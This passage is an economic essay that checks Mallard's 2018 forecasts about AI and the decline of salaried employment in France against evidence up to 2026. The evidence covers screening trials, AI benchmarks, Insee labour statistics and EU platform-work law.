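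Artificial intelligence may also make employees cheaper by lowering coordination costs. If €10,000 of the employee's €50,000 pays for supervision and software halves that amount, each task costs €90. The platform then saves no money unless freelancers lower their prices too, even if finding and checking them costs nothing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that firms might also grow because a company can copy what one of its AI agents has learned to all the others.

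The law also affects the comparison. Coase gives the example of a sales tax, which makes firms larger because it applies to market purchases but not to the same work done inside a firm. Heavier charges on wages than on freelance fees would make them smaller. Economics therefore offers some support for Boissy's claim that the future of salaried employment is partly a political choice.

Coase's theory also bears on Mariscal's dispute with Mallard over freedom. Coase, like French law, treats the right to direct the work as the mark of employment. A buyer who cannot specify a task in advance has to decide the details as the work goes on, and a freelancer who accepts those instructions is taking orders much as an employee does. If she insists on a new agreement for every change, she keeps her independence, but transaction costs rise again. Mallard's promise of freedom is therefore most credible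 for work that the client can describe fully beforehand.

A steady income also doesn't require a boss. Mallard's idea that employees buy security resembles a theory of the economist Frank Knight, who argued that confident people guarantee others an income and direct their work in return. Coase replied that a buyer can promise a contractor a fixed sum for a job without directing how it is done. He also doubted that many people would accept lower pay to have a boss. He thought that, if anything, people wanted to be their own masters, and mentioned reports that some small shopkeepers earned less than their assistants.

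## The forecasts against the record, 2018 to 2026

Mallard predicted that salaried employment would end in the near future but gave no firm date, so no deadline has passed. Eight years is still long enough to show the direction and rough pace of change. His two main forecasts have fared very differently. Artificial intelligence now matches or beats experts at work few people expected it to do by 2026, while salaried employment in France has barely declined.

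### Doctors, lawyers and professors

The best controlled evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 to either this procedure or one in which AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them spot tumours. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The women screened with AI also had fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, 1.55 per thousand against 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance.

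ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results from the same trial, in which AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. If reading scans were all of the expertise that Mallard priced at 70 centimes in the euro, a 44% saving would bring that down to about 39 centimes, whereas he forecast zero. That is still a large cut, and the software is now several years old. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports a forecast of fewer radiologists per patient better than a forecast of no radiologists at all.

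Lawyers may keep their title while their work changes. In April 2026 the economist Axelle Arquié told French deputies that in some trades AI captures the added value and the human only checks the result. She applied this to lawyers, consultants and translators, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l’intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l’emploi* (2026). A deputy, Olivier Fayssat, predicted that notaries would survive because someone must answer for the deeds, but that only one in ten of their clerks would. This was a guess, but it fits Mallard's split of the doctor's fee, in which the right to sign keeps its price.

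Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot (2026), in *IA et travail*, an opinion paper for a business school's think tank, likewise expect AI to take over parts of a lawyer's work, such as first drafts and standard summaries, rather than replace the lawyer. They add that this undermines hourly billing, because a client who knows that the first draft took four minutes will be reluctant to pay for four hours.

For professors, mathematics is the most striking case. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) had already surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs, and about 70%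 said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. This is evidence of worry, but not yet of lost posts. Still, it seems much less strange now than it did in 2018 that Mallard put university professors on his list.

### What is accelerating

The exponential claim did not specify what was doubling. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers two conflicting answers from the same set of experiments.

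Twenty AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight tasks that tested how well the models choose experiments in AI research and draw conclusions from them. The model proposed each experiment and a separate program carried it out, so skill at writing code hardly counted. Models and experts had the same limit on computing time. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning that it needed less than half the computing time to reach an equally good result. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

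On this measure, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, a rate of sixteenfold a year, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and measured only the quality of the final result, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, growing about 1.8-fold a year, with no significant sign of a change in pace. Forecasters can therefore support very different predictions depending on which measure they choose.

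The cost figures matter more for Mallard's argument about the price of expertise. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123. But the tasks were tidy, with a quick and reliable score to aim at. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested were about half as efficient, though that is too few tasks to be sure. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation.

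*TasteVal* also counts against Mallard's claim that linking pieces of information will keep its value. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI submissions and found that none contained a truly new component and that most of the better ones combined known methods. But 72% of the experts' submissions also combined known methods, and the AI did this work for about a thirtieth of the money.

### Empathy

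The Topol Review, commissioned by the British government to study technology in the health service, said in 2019 that empathy and compassion are essential human skills that AI cannot replicate. Mallard's chapter on expertise relies on a similar belief, but most of the evidence since 2019 suggests otherwise.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2025. Six directly compared written answers from AI and from doctors, and in five of those the raters found the AI significantly more empathetic. Pooling the four studies with comparable figures gave a gap of about one standard deviation. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an average AI answer would score higher than about five in six human ones. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston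 and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result, with 13 of 15 studies favouring AI. The two exceptions were both in dermatology.

These comparisons favour the machine in several ways. They used only text, so raters could not consider a doctor's voice, face or hands. The raters were usually doctors, students or stand-ins for the patient, and seldom the person who had asked the question. In one well-known study that Howcroft and colleagues include, raters judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic and only 4.6% of the doctors', but the doctors were answering strangers for free on Reddit. In another, on reconstructive surgery, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than the clinicians', but its brief ones did not differ significantly from them, so length may explain some of what raters call empathy.

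Longer replies take time to write, though, and a doctor on Mallard's reduced fee would not have that time. A program can write everyone four paragraphs in a patient tone. If patients come to accept reassurance in that form, the 20 centimes he set aside for the human relationship are no safer than the 70 for expertise. Doctors would still have the part of care that requires their physical presence, which none of these text comparisons measured.

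Relative wages offer another rough check on whether employers have begun to pay more for care and less for knowledge. The French statistics office, Insee, reports in *Emploi, chômage et revenus du travail* (2026) that real net pay in private-sector health occupations rose by 3.7% between 2019 and 2024, while it fell by 2.0% for managers, professionals and intermediate occupations outside health. Mallard would predict this pattern, but Insee attributes the rise to a government pay deal for health workers after the pandemic began and the fall to inflation, neither of which involves AI.

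### Who still has an employment contract

The forecast about salaried employment is easier to check, because Insee counts employees every year.

| France | Around 2018 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Employees as a share of people in work | 88.3% (2018) | 86.5% (2025) |
| Number of employees | 25.2 million (end of 2018) | 27.0 million (end of 2025) |
| Active micro-entrepreneurs | about 1.1 million (end of 2018) | over 2.0 million (end of 2024) |

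The two percentages come from Insee's *Emploi, chômage, revenus du travail* (2019) and *Une photographie du marché du travail en 2025*. They are not perfectly comparable, because the 2025 figure counts company heads who draw a salary from their own firm as independents. By Insee's comparison, the independents' share is now 13.5%, which is 1.3 points higher than in 2019 and the highest since 1998. Mallard was therefore right about the direction of change, but France has almost two million more employees than when the book came out, according to Insee's 2018 and latest counts.

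If employees' share of the workforce kept falling by 1.3 points every six years, it would take about 170 years to reach half. Mallard warns against such straight-line thinking, but even if the independents' share grows by the same factor every six years, it reaches half only around 2100. His forecast needs a sharp break from the recent trend, and there is none in the employment figures up to 2025.

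The growth in micro-entrepreneurs is better evidence for Mallard. They run small independent businesses under a simplified tax and social security status that France created in 2009. Salembier and Théron's *Earned income of self-employed persons in 2018* implies that there were about 1.1 million at the end of that year, and Insee counted more than two million at the end of 2024. Bpifrance Création's *La création d’entreprise en France* (2026) records 643,034 new businesses of all kinds in the first half of 2026, 11.7% more than a year earlier.

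Some of this growth comes from a rule change. Salembier and Théron note that the government doubled the turnover ceilings for the status in 2018, which let larger businesses in. Many people also use the status for a sideline. In Insee's survey of people in work, only 3.7%, or a little over a million, are micro-entrepreneurs, so a large part of the two million probably have another main job or a pension.

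Most of them also don't do anything like digital micro-temping. Insee (2026) followed people who took the status in 2018 and found that 28% still had it five years later. Of those, only 9% worked through a platform, down from 14% in the year they registered. Platforms dominated only in transport, where 65% of a mostly young group used them. Those who kept the status had an average turnover of €20,000 a year, before expenses and contributions, which was about the gross minimum wage for a full-time employee at the time. Many worked part-time, so this does not prove that independent work pays badly, but their situation is very different from that of the specialist who leaves her employer to keep the margin.

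Mallard named his system after agency temping, so short contracts are another test of his forecast. If companies were buying work in ever smaller pieces, the share of people on fixed-term and temporary contracts should have grown. It has fallen for three years in a row, to 9.4% of people in work, 0.9 points below its pre-pandemic level. Permanent employees and civil servants still make up 72.8%. *Devenir freelance*, from Apec, the French agency for managerial employment, dates the levelling-off of salaried work to the early 2000s, too early for AI to be the cause.

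The prediction that being an employee would be synonymous with incompetence has fared worst. In 2025, 48.8% of people in work in France had a higher-education degree. Even if every self-employed worker had one, about two employees in five would too. A degree is a crude measure of competence, but so many employees would not have one if only the least able had stayed on the payroll.

### Platform law

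Since the book came out, courts and legislators have been moving some platform workers back towards employment. In March 2020 the Cour de cassation held, in line with the Société Générale ruling, that an Uber driver's independence was fictitious and that he was an employee. He could not build up his own customer base or set his fares, and Uber could cut off his access to the app if he refused too many rides.

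A ruling of this kind helps one driver at a time, and only after he has gone to court. Before the directive on platform work, the French labour code presumed that anyone registered as self-employed was not an employee, and left the worker to prove otherwise. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), adopted in October 2024, national law must presume an employment contract when the facts point to a platform's direction and control of the work, and a platform that disagrees must prove that there is none. Each country decides in its own law which facts count. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so the figures above cannot show its effect on the number of employees.

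The directive also deals with the worker who cannot find out why her score has dropped. Platforms must explain important automated decisions, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. These rules also cover people who are genuinely self-employed, so a courier can have some protection from automated decisions without becoming an employee.

Spain had already passed a law in 2021 that presumes delivery couriers to be employees. The delivery company Glovo resisted for years and then announced in December 2024 that it would move its Spanish couriers onto employment contracts. Mallard treated platforms as the replacement for the *salariat*, but Glovo became a large employer because the law left it little choice. The directive does much less for a well-paid consultant who finds clients online and sets her own price, since nobody directs her work.

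### Missing jobs

AI could also shrink salaried employment without moving anyone into independent work, and there are signs of this in the United States. In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*, published by Axios, reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The report names AI only as a possible cause, and the 1.5 million figure depends on how one draws the trend.

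Suppose a company employs ten analysts, four leave over two years, and the company doesn't replace them because software does enough of their work. It has four fewer salaried jobs, but everyone who works for it is still an employee. In Mallard's account, the four would have left to sell the same work back to the company as freelancers. The French research bulletin Connaissance de l'emploi suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. It starts from the hypothesis that growth in self-employment leaves employers with more posts they cannot fill. The American estimate describes the opposite problem, in which people look for posts that companies no longer offer.

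In France, private salaried employment fell in 2025 while self-employment rose, as Mallard's forecast would suggest, but most of the fall was among apprentices. For the year to mid-2026, Insee (2026) forecast that the private sector would lose 56,000 apprentices and trainees on work-study contracts, and only 11,000 other employees. The state had cut its subsidies for hiring apprentices, so there is little need for a technological explanation. In mid-2026 private companies still had a million more employees than before the pandemic.

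Some French figures are larger. Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot open their paper with nearly five million jobs under threat by the end of the decade. At the April hearing, the committee's chairman, Frédéric Valletoux, corrected that reading of the underlying study, which estimates the share of tasks that AI could automate and excludes any effect on demand. The economist Simon Bunel told the same hearing that estimates of exposed jobs in rich countries run from 5% to 60%. In his own work on AI from before 2021, companies that adopted it cut the jobs it targeted and added others. He also warned that a struggling company may use AI as an excuse for cuts it would have made anyway.

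### Assistants and implants

Mallard's forecast of an assistant that shops for its owner has partly come true. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting American users of ChatGPT buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation. The user still chose the product and confirmed the payment, whereas Mallard's assistant would do both by itself. OpenAI took a fee from the seller and said that this did not affect the ranking of products. In January 2026 it announced tests of advertising in ChatGPT, which would appear separately from the answers. Mallard assumed that the assistant would serve only its user, which may not hold if sellers and advertisers also pay the company that runs it.

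Thought-controlled devices also exist, on a very small scale. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024 and two years later reported 21 people in its trials. They have severe paralysis, and the implant restores something they lost to illness or injury by letting them move a cursor or type by thinking. No healthy person has yet had such an implant to get ahead at work.
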